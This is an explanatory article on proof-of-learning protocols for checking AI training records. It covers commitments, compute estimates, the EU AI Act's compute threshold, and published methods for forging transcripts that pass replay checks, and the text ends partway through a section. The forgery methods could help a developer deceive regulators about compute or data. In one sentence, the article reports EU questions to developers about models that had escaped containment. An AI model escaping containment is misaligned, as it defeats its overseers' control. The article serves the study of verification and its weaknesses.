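# Proof-of-Learning Protocols and Forged Training Records

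## What is a training transcript, and who wants it checked?

A training transcript is the record a developer keeps while training a machine-learning model: copies of the model saved at intervals, the order of the training data, the settings, and the random numbers that shaped the run. A second party can use this record to rerun parts of the training and check whether the results match. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed such a record as evidence that someone had done the work of training a particular model, and gave this kind of protocol its name, proof-of-learning (PoL). The prover is the party that trained the model and makes a claim about the training, and the verifier, which might be a court, a customer, a regulator or another state, checks that claim.

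The first intended uses were commercial. Regulators are interested for a different reason. A finished model is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from it what data or how much computing went into training it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) observed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that customers and governments mostly take developers' word for this, based on their reputation.

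### What happens in a training run

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by way of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. At each step the software takes a small group of training examples, called a batch (a thousand passages of text, say), and measures how badly the model predicts them. That measure is the loss. The software then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if the weight moved slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and a gradient step moves the weights against it:

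Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇L(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here Wᵢ is the weights after step i, L is the average loss over the batch, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48.

Most large models are trained with optimizers that keep running averages of earlier gradients, called the optimizer state. This state matters for record-keeping because the weights alone do not determine the next step. Two runs with identical weights and the same batch will diverge if the weights have been moving steadily in one direction in one run but not in the other.

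A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training, for example every thousand steps. Developers save checkpoints anyway so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. A random seed is the starting number for a random-number generator. The same generator started with seed 42 will shuffle a given data set into the same order every time, so recording the seed is enough to reproduce the order.

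Choi and colleagues write the transcript as T = {D, M, W}, where D is the training data in order, M is the settings, including seeds, and W is the series of checkpoints. A segment is the set of training steps between two consecutive checkpoints. To replay a segment, the verifier starts from its first checkpoint, runs the recorded batches under the recorded settings, and compares the result with the segment's last checkpoint. The two seldom match exactly, even when everyone is honest, because chips do not always round their arithmetic in the same way.

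The record has gaps between checkpoints because each copy of the model is so large. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) puts one copy of a 405-billion-weight model at about 810 GB. A large computing cluster can easily store a hundred consecutive steps, which come to 81 TB, but it could not as easily store every step of a long run.

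### Hashes, Merkle trees and commitments

A transcript would be weak evidence if the prover could rewrite it after learning which part the verifier meant to examine. The usual remedy uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. SHA-256, a common choice, reduces an 810 GB checkpoint to 64 characters, and changing one digit anywhere in the checkpoint produces an unrelated string.

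*Training Witnesses* (2026), a protocol for proving which data went into a model, relies heavily on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. It assumes that a dishonest trainer controls the training script, the data pipeline, the memory and the storage, but cannot find such a pair or break signatures and commitments of comparable strength.

A Merkle tree extends hashing to large collections. For eight batches of data, the prover hashes each batch, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes again, producing four hashes, then two, then one, called the root. To show that batch five belonged to the collection, the prover discloses that batch and three hashes, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. For a million batches, the path takes about twenty hashes, so a prover can reveal a small part of a large record and keep the rest private.

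A commitment is a published hash that fixes a record without revealing it. A developer might publish the hash of its data order on 1 March and hand over the file in June, when anyone can recompute the hash and compare. The developer adds a random string to the file before hashing it, so that outsiders can't confirm a guess at the contents by hashing the guess. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a developer publish one such hash before training starts, covering the model's architecture and the Merkle roots of the data set and of the initial weights.

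A commitment prevents a developer from changing its training record later, which is most useful when the developer has to commit before it knows what the verifier will ask. It doesn't show that the record is true, because a developer can commit to an invented data set as easily as to a real one.

### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. For dense transformers, the type of language model in which every weight takes part in processing every token, a simple rule gives a good approximation:

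compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the weights, and tokens are the word fragments that the software cuts the training text into. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight per token. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and computing the gradient takes about four more operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta's report on the model gives the same figure.

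The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both this method and a hardware-based one, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, the values in one of the Commission's worked examples, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take that many chips about 54 days.

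The two methods use different evidence. Parameters and tokens appear in a training transcript, while chips and hours appear in a data centre's records. If someone can see both, a developer who lies about one set of figures has to keep it consistent with the other.

### Four claims and the lies that go with them

Jia and colleagues had ownership disputes in mind first. A company releases a model or has it stolen, and someone else claims to own it. The likely cheat is the thief, who has the final weights and wants credit for training they didn't do. Jia and colleagues assume that the thief knows the architecture and settings, has the entire training set, and lacks only the owner's random choices, such as the seeds and the make-up of the batches. They define a spoof as a false transcript that passes verification and takes less work to produce than honest training, since forgery would otherwise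 make no sense for the thief.

The other case in the 2021 paper is outsourced work, where a developer pays outside workers to do some of the training. A worker might bill for a thousand steps after running a hundred. Jia and colleagues also want to catch corrupted updates, whether they come from sabotage or faulty hardware. Lighter methods for checking contractors include planting a watermark in the training data and querying the finished model for it. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for auditing outsourced training, acknowledges that these methods help establish ownership or the use of certain data, but they do not show that the contractor followed the agreed procedure.

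The thief and the idle contractor lie in the same direction. Both are overclaiming compute, which means reporting more training work than they did.

A claim about data can be false even when the prover reports the amount of work truthfully. The prover may have trained on one data set and reported another, perhaps because the real one broke a website's terms of service or contained material on software exploits that a regulator had forbidden. A developer might also list safety-related training data that it never used. This kind of cheating is hard to catch because the prover has a real training run and real checkpoints, and may be willing to use as much computation again to disguise them. Choi and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data (PoTD), in which the verifier must reject a false data set from any adversary, however much computation the forgery takes, as long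 as that amount is feasible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes an intermediate position. If the verifier already tracks the prover's chips, it may be able to assume that the prover had no more compute for forging than the declared run would have used. This assumption makes the goal usefully less strict, but it depends on the verifier tracking the chips accurately.

A developer might lie in either direction about the last claim, the quantity of compute. Underclaiming compute means reporting less training work than took place, for example to stay below a legal threshold. A developer could do this by leaving a late phase of training out of the transcript. Overclaiming has a new motive here, which is to hide other training. Suppose inspectors know how many chips a company has and that the chips were busy all spring. If the company spent half of that time on a forbidden model,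 it could inflate the record of a permitted model to account for those hours.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a monitoring scheme in which this second lie would matter a great deal. Inspectors would sample chips, read logs of the weights held in their memory, and ask the owner for a transcript explaining each set of weights. Establishing which runs took place would be part of the evidence that none was forbidden.

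Replay is much better at detecting overclaiming than underclaiming. A verifier can test fabricated steps in a transcript by replaying them, but can't replay steps that the developer ran and never recorded. Verifying a ceiling on a developer's total compute therefore requires evidence from outside the transcript.

### The covert adversary

Shavit, like Choi and colleagues, assumes that the cheat is what cryptographers call a covert adversary. Such a party would gain from breaking the rule, but does so only if it expects to keep looking compliant.

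Suppose a prover gains g from a successful lie and loses l if it is caught, and the verifier catches the lie with probability p. A prover that simply weighs expected gains against expected losses will lie when (1 − p) × g is larger than p × l, or equivalently when p is below g / (g + l). If the loss is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The provers that Choi and colleagues describe are more cautious, since they lie only when they believe they will very probably escape detection.

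Verification needs some such assumption because checking everything is impractical. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that reran every training run in full would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. It has to check a sample instead, which deters only those who mind being caught. A company with a large business to lose seems likely to mind. So may a state that wants its treaty partners to keep their side of a bargain. Shavit's precedent is the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for assurance about American ones. A model thief seems less likely to be deterred, since they may have little to lose by trying.

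Choi and colleagues also assume that the verifier can see the training data and weights and can be trusted to keep them secret. A company might give its own regulator that access, but two rival states would be unlikely to give it to each other.

### The European compute threshold

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is one "with systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, and the model's provider then takes on extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times that much compute. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the provision consolidated to 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 and marks no amendment, although the Commission can change the number by delegated act. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a comparable threshold of 10^26 until it was revoked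 in 2025.

The developer supplies the compute figure. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The Commission may also designate an unreported model that it becomes aware of. Its guidelines let providers choose how to estimate the figure, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24 when the true figure is 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

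The total also depends on which compute is counted. The guidelines include compute spent generating non-public synthetic training data, even for samples the developer discarded. They exclude failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which the developer distilled the one in question. A verifier would therefore need to know the purpose of each block of computing as well as its size.

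The Commission has had stronger enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These powers increase the penalty for a covert adversary who is caught, but they do less to increase the chance of detection, which also matters for deterrence. A request for information yields the provider's own records, and an evaluation measures a model's capabilities, which are only loosely related to its training compute.

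Enforcement of the AI Act has begun, but on other matters. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November 2026, mentions first enforcement actions and describes questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. The same month, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised an open letter to EU leaders from several civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers. The signatories objected that the law's most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including those about compute use.

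## How does the original proof-of-learning protocol work?

The protocol relies on the model's owner having copies of the model from many stages of training, while a thief has only the finished weights. If the owner can show a credible path from random weights to the finished model, and nobody can construct such a path with less computation than training requires, then the path is evidence that the owner did the training. Jia and colleagues require that, in expectation, verification take no more computation than training, and that producing a passing transcript by any dishonest method take at least as much computation as training.

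The original proof-of-learning protocol is meant to let developers use it without changing how they train. The prover only adds some logging and does not provide a cryptographic proof that the arithmetic was right.

### What the prover records

A transcript has four parts, written (W, I, H, A). W is the series of weights that the prover saves every k steps. I lists the data set indices of the training examples in each batch. H contains a hash of each batch, and A contains auxiliary information such as the architecture, the loss function, the optimizer and the learning rate at each step.

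Only the weights take up much space. Recording a batch of 128 images takes 128 index numbers and one short hash, so the prover can log those at every step and save the weights less often.

When training ends, the prover encrypts the record with the verifier's public key, so that only the verifier can read it, and signs it with its own private key. It then publishes the record or just the signature, either with a timestamp or on a public ledger. This prevents a thief who copies the file later from claiming to have published it first. The prover has to know who the verifier will be before encrypting the record.

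The training data can stay private until there is a dispute, which Jia and colleagues call lazy verification. The prover publishes the batch hashes at the start and hands over a batch only when the verifier asks for it. The hashes commit the prover to specific data, so a cheat can't publish an invented series of weights and then search for data that appears to produce it.

The code Jia and colleagues released is simpler than the protocol in the paper. It hashes the whole data set once instead of hashing each batch, and it leaves out the encryption and the timestamp. The single hash commits the prover to a collection of images but not to the order in which the model received them, so it protects less well against a prover who rewrites the batches later.

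### Checking the starting weights

The verifier has to check the starting weights before it replays any training steps. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, record them accurately, and claim that the first checkpoint, which is the owner's finished model, was a lucky random start. The recorded steps would all pass the replay.

Developers draw starting weights from a few standard distributions, usually a normal or uniform distribution centred on zero whose width depends on the size of the layer. The prover has to name one from a public list. For each layer, the verifier then runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether a sample came from a given distribution. It finds

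D = maxₓ |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

where Fₙ(x) is the share of the layer's weights that are at most x, and F(x) is the share that the named distribution predicts. The test turns D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the prover is telling the truth. If any layer's p-value is below a chosen level, the verifier rejects the transcript.

Training quickly makes a model's weights distinguishable from a random start. Jia and colleagues tested two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and the much larger ResNet-50, at a significance level of 0.01. On average, some layer of ResNet-20 failed the test after seven training steps, and some layer of ResNet-50 failed after one. When it failed, ResNet-20 classified 10.5% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A thief therefore can't pass off a usefully trained model as a random start, at least not without altering it first.

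The test checks only how the values in a layer are distributed, so it can't tell a random arrangement of weights from a deliberate one with the same distribution. It can also reject honest initializations. ResNet-20 has about 20 layers, and if the verifier tests each at a significance level of 0.01, an honest initialization will fail at least one test about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). A network with more layers needs a stricter level for each layer to keep this rate from rising.

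Many honest developers train an existing model further instead of starting from random weights. The prover must then also supply a transcript for that earlier model, and for any models before it, back to one that started from random weights. The verifier can keep a list of transcripts it has already accepted, so that checking an earlier model only requires a lookup.

### Replaying the largest updates

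The verifier then goes through the run one epoch at a time, an epoch being one full pass through the training data. It measures how far the weights moved in each segment of the epoch, ranks the segments by that distance, and replays the top Q. For each of these, it first checks the recorded batches against their hashes in H. The replay then gives new weights W′. If W is the segment's last checkpoint, the segment passes when

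d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. A single failure is enough to reject the transcript. The usual choice for d is the ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small, since a large step can overshoot the point where the loss is lowest, and because a forger who joins unrelated pieces of training will probably leave a large jump where they meet. Checking only these updates saves a lot of computing, but it gives no assurance about forgeries whose false steps are small. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, describes this rule as a direct precedent for using signals in the training record to choose which steps to replay.

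### What it costs

For a run of E epochs with S steps each, the prover stores (E·S/k)·|W| of data, where |W| is the size of one checkpoint. The verifier's work is O(E·Q·k·C), where C is the compute needed for one training step. The verifier replays a fraction Q·k/S of the training steps, regardless of the number of epochs.

ResNet-20, for example, has about 270,000 weights, according to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a later analysis by many of the same researchers. In the original experiments, it was trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in total. Each checkpoint takes up 1.08 MB when stored in 32-bit numbers. If the verifier replays one segment per epoch (Q = 1), the resource requirements are as follows.

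| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 (0.26%) |
| 100 | 780 | 0.84 GB | 20,000 (26%) |
| 390 | 200 | 0.22 GB | 78,000 (100%) |

A large k saves the prover storage but makes the verifier replay more of the training. At k = 100, an epoch has only about four segments, so replaying the one with the largest update repeats about a quarter of the training. The released code defaults to k = 100 and Q = 2, which raises the share to 51%.

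The storage figures are for weights alone. The code also saves the optimizer state, which for this model is roughly one more number per weight, so 0.84 GB becomes about 1.7 GB. Jia and colleagues halve the size of the weights by storing them as 16-bit numbers, which they found adds very little error. They considered storing hashes instead of the weights, but replays are seldom exact, so the hashes wouldn't match.

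Verification can also expose much of the private training data. The expected share of the data set that the verifier sees is 1 − (1 − Q·k/S)ᴱ. At k = 1 and Q = 1, the verifier replays only 0.26% of the steps but is expected to see about 40% of the data over 200 epochs, because each epoch reuses every image in a different batch. At k = 100, the verifier will almost certainly see all of it. Jia and colleagues suggest secure multi-party computation, which would let the two parties compute on the data jointly without revealing it, but verification would then require more computation.

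### Setting the tolerance

If δ is too small, the verifier will reject honest provers because of rounding differences, and if it is too large, the verifier will accept steps that never happened. Jia and colleagues choose δ using a reference distance, d_ref, which is the distance between two models trained independently with the same architecture and data, but with different random starting weights and batch order. The value of δ must lie between the largest reproduction error in honest replays and d_ref.

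For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, d_ref, the distance between two trained models with the same design and data, is 71.4 in ℓ₂ distance. Fang and colleagues got almost the same figure from their own runs and compared it with the length of the weight vector, about 55. The two models are further apart than either is from a model whose weights are all zero.

The tolerance δ should be below the reference distance d_ref, which is 71.4 here, but the 2021 work doesn't settle on one value. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a summary for a wider audience, puts δ two orders of magnitude below d_ref, or about 0.7. At that tolerance, a segment would pass even if every one of the 270,000 weights were wrong by 0.001, because the reproduction error would be 0.52. The full paper suggests another rule of thumb, the average size of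 a few training updates. The code's default ℓ₂ tolerance is 10, which is 14% of d_ref.

Part of the difference comes from k. Errors build up over a segment, so a prover who saves fewer checkpoints needs a looser tolerance, and the code's default tolerance is meant for segments of 100 steps. But a forger can also exploit a looser tolerance.

The tolerance also has to allow for the number of checks. Jia and colleagues treat the checks as independent, so the probabilities of passing multiply. Suppose an honest segment passes 99.9% of the time. An honest transcript with 200 segments to replay would then pass only about 82% of the time, and two such transcripts in a chain would both pass about 67% of the time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this could limit long chains of models, each trained from the one before, but they had no practical experience to judge how serious the problem would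 be.

### Why the verifier replays short segments

A simpler check would be to rerun the whole training from the recorded start and see whether it gives the same model. This doesn't work, and the reason for its failure is also the first part of the security argument. Jia and colleagues add a noise term to the gradient step:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ) + zₜ

where zₜ is noise from the chips and low-level software. They assume that the noise is independent from one step to the next and always has the same distribution.

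Entropy measures how many bits it takes to specify an outcome. Once the current weights, the batch and the settings are known, the only uncertainty about the next weights comes from the noise. Each step therefore adds the same amount of entropy, so the entropy of the whole path grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the noise added just one bit per step, there would be 2⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible paths through the ResNet-20 run. Even with the right batches and starting weights, a thief would have practically no chance of recreating the owner's exact path.

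The proof of this result relies on the assumption about noise, which Fang and colleagues later called "(over)simplified". The theorem is also about the number of paths, not the distance between them. In a problem with a single lowest point, training could follow countless slightly different paths and still end up in nearly the same place each time. Only experiments can show whether a neural network's training paths separate.

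In the experiments, the reproduction error and d_ref are far apart. The table gives the reproduction error, measured in ℓ₂ distance, as a fraction of d_ref for honest reruns with the same starting weights and batches. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10, with 100 classes.

| Model and data | One step | Whole run | Whole run with deterministic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
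| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.002 | 0.815 | 0.816 |

After a full rerun, ResNet-20 was nearly as far from the original as an unrelated model would be, but the error over a single step was tiny. The last column shows runs in which the software avoided operations known to vary from run to run. This reduced the error for ResNet-20 but made no difference for ResNet-50. It also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Short segments worked better. On CIFAR-10, even a whole epoch between checkpoints gave a smaller error than deterministic operations did over the full run.

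The error changed little with the learning rate until the rate reached 1, when the error rose sharply. Training is probably unstable at that rate, so a small difference grows within a few steps.

It's less clear how well the protocol works when the hardware changes. Jia and colleagues require that verification succeed even if the verifier's machines differ from the prover's, and they describe the protocol as robust to variation in hardware and software. But their experiments measure the noise between repeated runs and don't separately compare different types of chip. Their code also crops and flips the training images at random without saving the seed, so a replay uses slightly different images. If the published experiments used the same procedure, they overstate the noise from hardware.

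The security argument relies on noise as secret information that only the owner has, but the verifier needs as little noise as possible. Jia and colleagues expected that better random-number generators could remove most of it, and they welcomed this because replays would become more exact. The entropy argument would then be much weaker, and the protocol would depend more on keeping the starting weights and batch order secret.

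### Running gradient descent backwards

A thief doesn't need the owner's path, only some path that ends at the stolen weights. The obvious place to start is the end. Given Wₜ, the thief looks for weights Wₜ₋₁ that a training step would have turned into Wₜ:

Wₜ₋₁ = Wₜ + η · ∇L(Wₜ₋₁)

The unknown weights are on both sides of the equation, because the gradient depends on where the step began. No known formula solves this equation for a neural network. The thief has to guess the weights, compute the gradient there, and correct the guess until the two sides agree. Each guess requires a gradient computation, which is most of the work in a training step. Going back one step therefore takes at least about as much computation as going forward one, and usually more.

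Jia and colleagues prove, as a companion to their entropy theorem, that the backward path has at least as much entropy as the forward one, and more if several earlier states could have led to the same weights. They think this condition holds for neural networks but don't prove it. They explicitly conjecture that inverting a training run with numerical root-finding will always take at least as much computation as training the same model.

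Even if the conjecture is true, a thief could try to get around it in two ways. One is to take fewer, larger steps backwards. The researchers tested this on LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, inverting 50 steps in each of 35 repetitions. At learning rates above 10⁻⁴, the error soon grew too large for the steps to be valid, and inversion took at least ten times as many gradient computations as training.

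They also inverted 50 steps of the larger networks. The resulting transcripts had errors of 4.8% of d_ref for ResNet-20 and 1.6% for ResNet-50, compared with 0.1% and 0.2% for honest single steps. A verifier with a tolerance of 1% of d_ref would reject both transcripts, but one who reused the code's default of 14%, which is meant for much longer segments, would accept both. The verifier could still detect the forgery from its starting weights. When the researchers trained ResNet-20 for 50 steps and then inverted all 50, the resulting weights failed the initialization test with a smallest p-value of about 10⁻²⁸.

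A thief could also try to forge a proof without inverting training steps. The conjecture covers only one family of methods, but the protocol's second condition on computation must hold for every method. Fang and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether finding a valid path to a neural network's final weights takes less computation if you already have those weights, and that a proof either way would require advances in the theory of learning.

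### The forgeries that Jia and colleagues tried

Jia and colleagues distinguish four kinds of spoof:

- Retraining-based spoofing reproduces the owner's transcript exactly.
- Stochastic spoofing produces a different transcript for the same final weights, in which every step is valid.
- Structurally correct spoofing produces a transcript with invalid steps that passes anyway.
- Distillation-based spoofing produces a valid transcript for an altered copy of the model that performs about as well.

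The entropy argument is meant to counter exact reproduction, and the inversion argument is the main defense against stochastic spoofing. The check of the starting weights is meant to catch altered copies. A thief might fine-tune the stolen model or prune it (remove weights that matter little), but any short path from the stolen model has a first checkpoint that is visibly not random. None of these defenses works against someone who queries a model many times and trains an imitation on its answers. That person has done real training and can produce an honest transcript of it, and the protocol cannot connect the imitation to the original.

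Only structurally correct spoofing required a test of the top-Q rule. The researchers acted as the thief and built a transcript by joining two real training runs. In the first, they trained a new model from random weights for a short time, which gave the transcript a valid beginning. In the second, they fine-tuned the stolen model for one epoch, which gave it a valid end. Every step was real except the one joining the two runs, where the weights jumped from the new model to the stolen one.

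The jump was about as large as d_ref and far larger than any honest update, so a verifier using the top-Q rule would find it by replaying only the largest update in each epoch. This meant replaying 200 of the run's 78,000 steps. Replaying 200 steps chosen at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump, so the top-Q rule is clearly better against this forgery.

The thief could also try to avoid a jump by steering the new model gradually towards the stolen one. The direct way is to add a term to the loss function that penalises distance from the stolen weights. But the transcript has to state the loss function, which would then contain the weights that the training is supposed to produce. A subtler thief would keep the ordinary loss function and look for training data that happens to push the model in the right direction. Jia and colleagues argue that gradient methods can't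 find such data, since the distance between the current weights and the stolen ones doesn't depend on the data. But the weights after the next step do depend on it, so a thief willing to do the extra computation can follow the gradient through the update. The evidence against this attack is therefore also experimental. Fang and colleagues tried to construct data in a similar way and found that getting closer to the stolen model tended to make the training loss worse, and vice versa.

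Jia and colleagues identified a weakness in their own top-Q rule. A thief who knows Q can run Q genuine training steps in each epoch at a very high learning rate. These steps produce the largest updates, so the verifier checks only them and misses the false steps. To counter this, they suggested increasing Q, adding some random replays, or checking the model's accuracy during training, since such large updates would probably sharply reduce it for a while. Fang and colleagues later used this weakness to build a working forgery. They also built one that exploits the fixed tolerance and passes even when the verifier replays every segment.

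## How can a forged transcript pass the original check?

The original check relies on three assumptions about how hard it is to invent a path to a stolen model: finding data that moves a model to weights chosen in advance takes a lot of compute, a replay within a fixed tolerance indicates a real training step, and the largest updates in each epoch are a good guide to the rest. Researchers have since built forgeries that take little compute and exploit the fixed tolerance and the focus on large updates. Attempts to steer a model to chosen weights with specially made data have failed so far, although nobody has proved that this is impossible.

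### Altering data to reach chosen weights

Jia and colleagues assumed that a thief could modify the training data, and *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) based its attacks on that assumption. An adversarial example is an image with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find these changes by gradient descent, adjusting the pixels instead of the weights. Zhang and colleagues wanted to use the same technique to change a batch of images until one training step on it would move a model to weights the forger had chosen.

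In their simplest attack, the forger trains a new model honestly for a short time and then alters one batch so that the last step lands on the stolen model. This last step would be a large jump, and the top-Q rule would select it for replay. But the replay would succeed, because the altered batch really would produce the jump. To find the pixel changes R, the forger minimises

d(W − η · ∇L(W; X + R), W_T) + d(R, 0)

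where W is the weights before the last step, X is the original batch and W_T is the stolen model. The second term keeps the changes small. The expression already contains a gradient, so minimising it requires second derivatives, which are expensive to compute.

The attack didn't work. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues spent about 4,600 seconds each on the forgery and on honest training. The forgery's reproduction error was 28% of d_ref, the distance between two independently trained models, while the honest transcript's was 3.3%. On CIFAR-100, the error was 66% for the forgery and 33% for the honest transcript. Zhang and colleagues called this attack a strawman and moved on to others. Fang and colleagues write that Zhang and colleagues described the attack without evaluating it, which overlooks this test. Fang and colleagues' own version also failed to converge.

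Fang and colleagues explain the failure by comparing the size of an image with the size of the model. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 integers from 0 to 255, and the forger would have to use these to control an update to the 270,000 weights of ResNet-20, so most updates would be out of reach. But the forger can alter a whole batch, which weakens this argument. A batch of 128 images has 393,216 pixel values, more than the number of weights. Both groups' failed attempts are better evidence, though only about the optimisation methods they tried.

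### Placing checkpoints closer together than the tolerance

Zhang and colleagues had more success altering the data so that training on it hardly changes the model. The forger invents a series of checkpoints, each within δ of the one before. A replay from any checkpoint then ends about where it started, within δ of the next one, so the segment passes.

The forger first needs starting weights that are close to the stolen model and still look random. Zhang and colleagues draw one value for each weight from the required distribution, then put the largest value where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't detect this because it ignores the order of the values. The remaining checkpoints can be evenly spaced points on a straight line from these starting weights to the stolen ones.

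Finding data that produces almost no change is much easier than finding data that produces a particular change. A model changes little when trained on a batch it already predicts well, so the forger only has to alter the images in a way that lowers the loss. On CIFAR-10, a short optimisation reduced the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared length of the gradient from 61 to 0.12.

By Zhang and colleagues' count, a forged step costs 31 gradient computations: ten rounds of optimisation at three each, plus one for the step itself. Honest training took 78,000 steps with one gradient computation each, so the forgery is cheaper if it has fewer than about 2,516 steps. They also tested a faster version that optimises all k batches of a segment together, as if the model stayed at the segment's first checkpoint throughout. They prove that this shortcut adds an error of at most

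η²αβ(k − 1)(k − 2)/2

where α and β are upper bounds on the first and second derivatives of the loss. The bound grows roughly with the square of k, but it stays small as long as the gradients do.

The table gives the number of steps for which each version worked. To work, a forgery had to have a smaller reproduction error than an honest transcript under four measures of distance and take less time to produce. All of these tests used k = 100.

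| Model and data | Honest steps | One batch at a time | Whole segment at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

If a forgery has too few steps, its checkpoints are too far apart, and if it has too many, forging takes longer than training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a verifier can't stop the attack by requiring a minimum number of steps. This is plausible for the ImageNet model, where the longest forgery had nearly as many steps as the honest run, but less convincing for the CIFAR models, where the longest forgery had under 8% as many.

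Other simple defenses also failed. Jia and colleagues had suggested checking the model's accuracy during training, so Zhang and colleagues adjusted the invented checkpoints until their accuracy rose much as it does in an honest run. They also forged a transcript using images that the owner had never trained on, so that the verifier couldn't expose the forgery by comparing the two data sets. Forging was faster than honest training even when the forger used a Tesla T4, the slowest of the four chips they tested, and the owner used a Tesla V100, the fastest.

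### Who chooses the settings?

Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original protocol, first responded in a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* They noticed that even the honest reproduction errors in the attack paper were about a tenth of those in the 2021 work. They had never got errors that small when they created and verified a transcript on different machines, so they suspected that Zhang and colleagues had used the same machine for both. That would mean assuming that a forger has access to the verifier's hardware.

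Their other objection, developed in the later paper, was to the settings. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues used k = 100 and a tolerance of 0.1, or 10% of d_ref. Fang and colleagues argue that the verifier should choose k, and that a smaller k allows a smaller tolerance. When they reduced both by a factor of ten, the attack no longer converged. Gradients of almost zero are hard to produce, partly because deep-learning software adds small constants to some calculations for numerical stability, which keeps the loss above zero even when the prediction is perfect.

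The objection is fair, but the attack's settings were not unusual. The code released with the original protocol also defaults to k = 100, with a tolerance of 14% of d_ref for ResNet-20. Zhang and colleagues understood the 2021 paper to recommend an even longer interval of one checkpoint per epoch. In an ownership dispute, the verifier also has limited control over k, because the owner has to save the checkpoints during training, possibly years before there is a verifier. A small k would have to be a published standard that owners follow in advance, and they would have to pay for the extra storage.

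The two groups also disagree about how much computation the attack takes. Fang and colleagues timed the code that Zhang and colleagues eventually released and found that computing the second derivatives took over 20 times as long as computing an ordinary gradient. They estimate that one round of optimisation takes the same computation as 14 training steps, and that a forged step with ten rounds takes the same as 144. The slower version of the attack would then save computation only if it used fewer than about 540 forged steps, which is too few to pass under all four distance measures on either CIFAR data set. Zhang and colleagues' timings imply that each forged step on CIFAR-10 takes the same computation as about 20 training steps. These figures are hard to reconcile, but the dispute matters less now because Fang and colleagues found a way to exploit the same weakness with far less computation.

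### Recording a near-zero learning rate

A forger can also shrink the updates by reporting a tiny learning rate, which avoids the work Zhang and colleagues did to make the gradient small. Fang and colleagues call this the infinitesimal update attack. The forger again places checkpoints between some random starting weights and the stolen model, then records a learning rate so low that k training steps move the model by less than δ. The forger can use any data, including random values, because the data has almost no effect on the replay.

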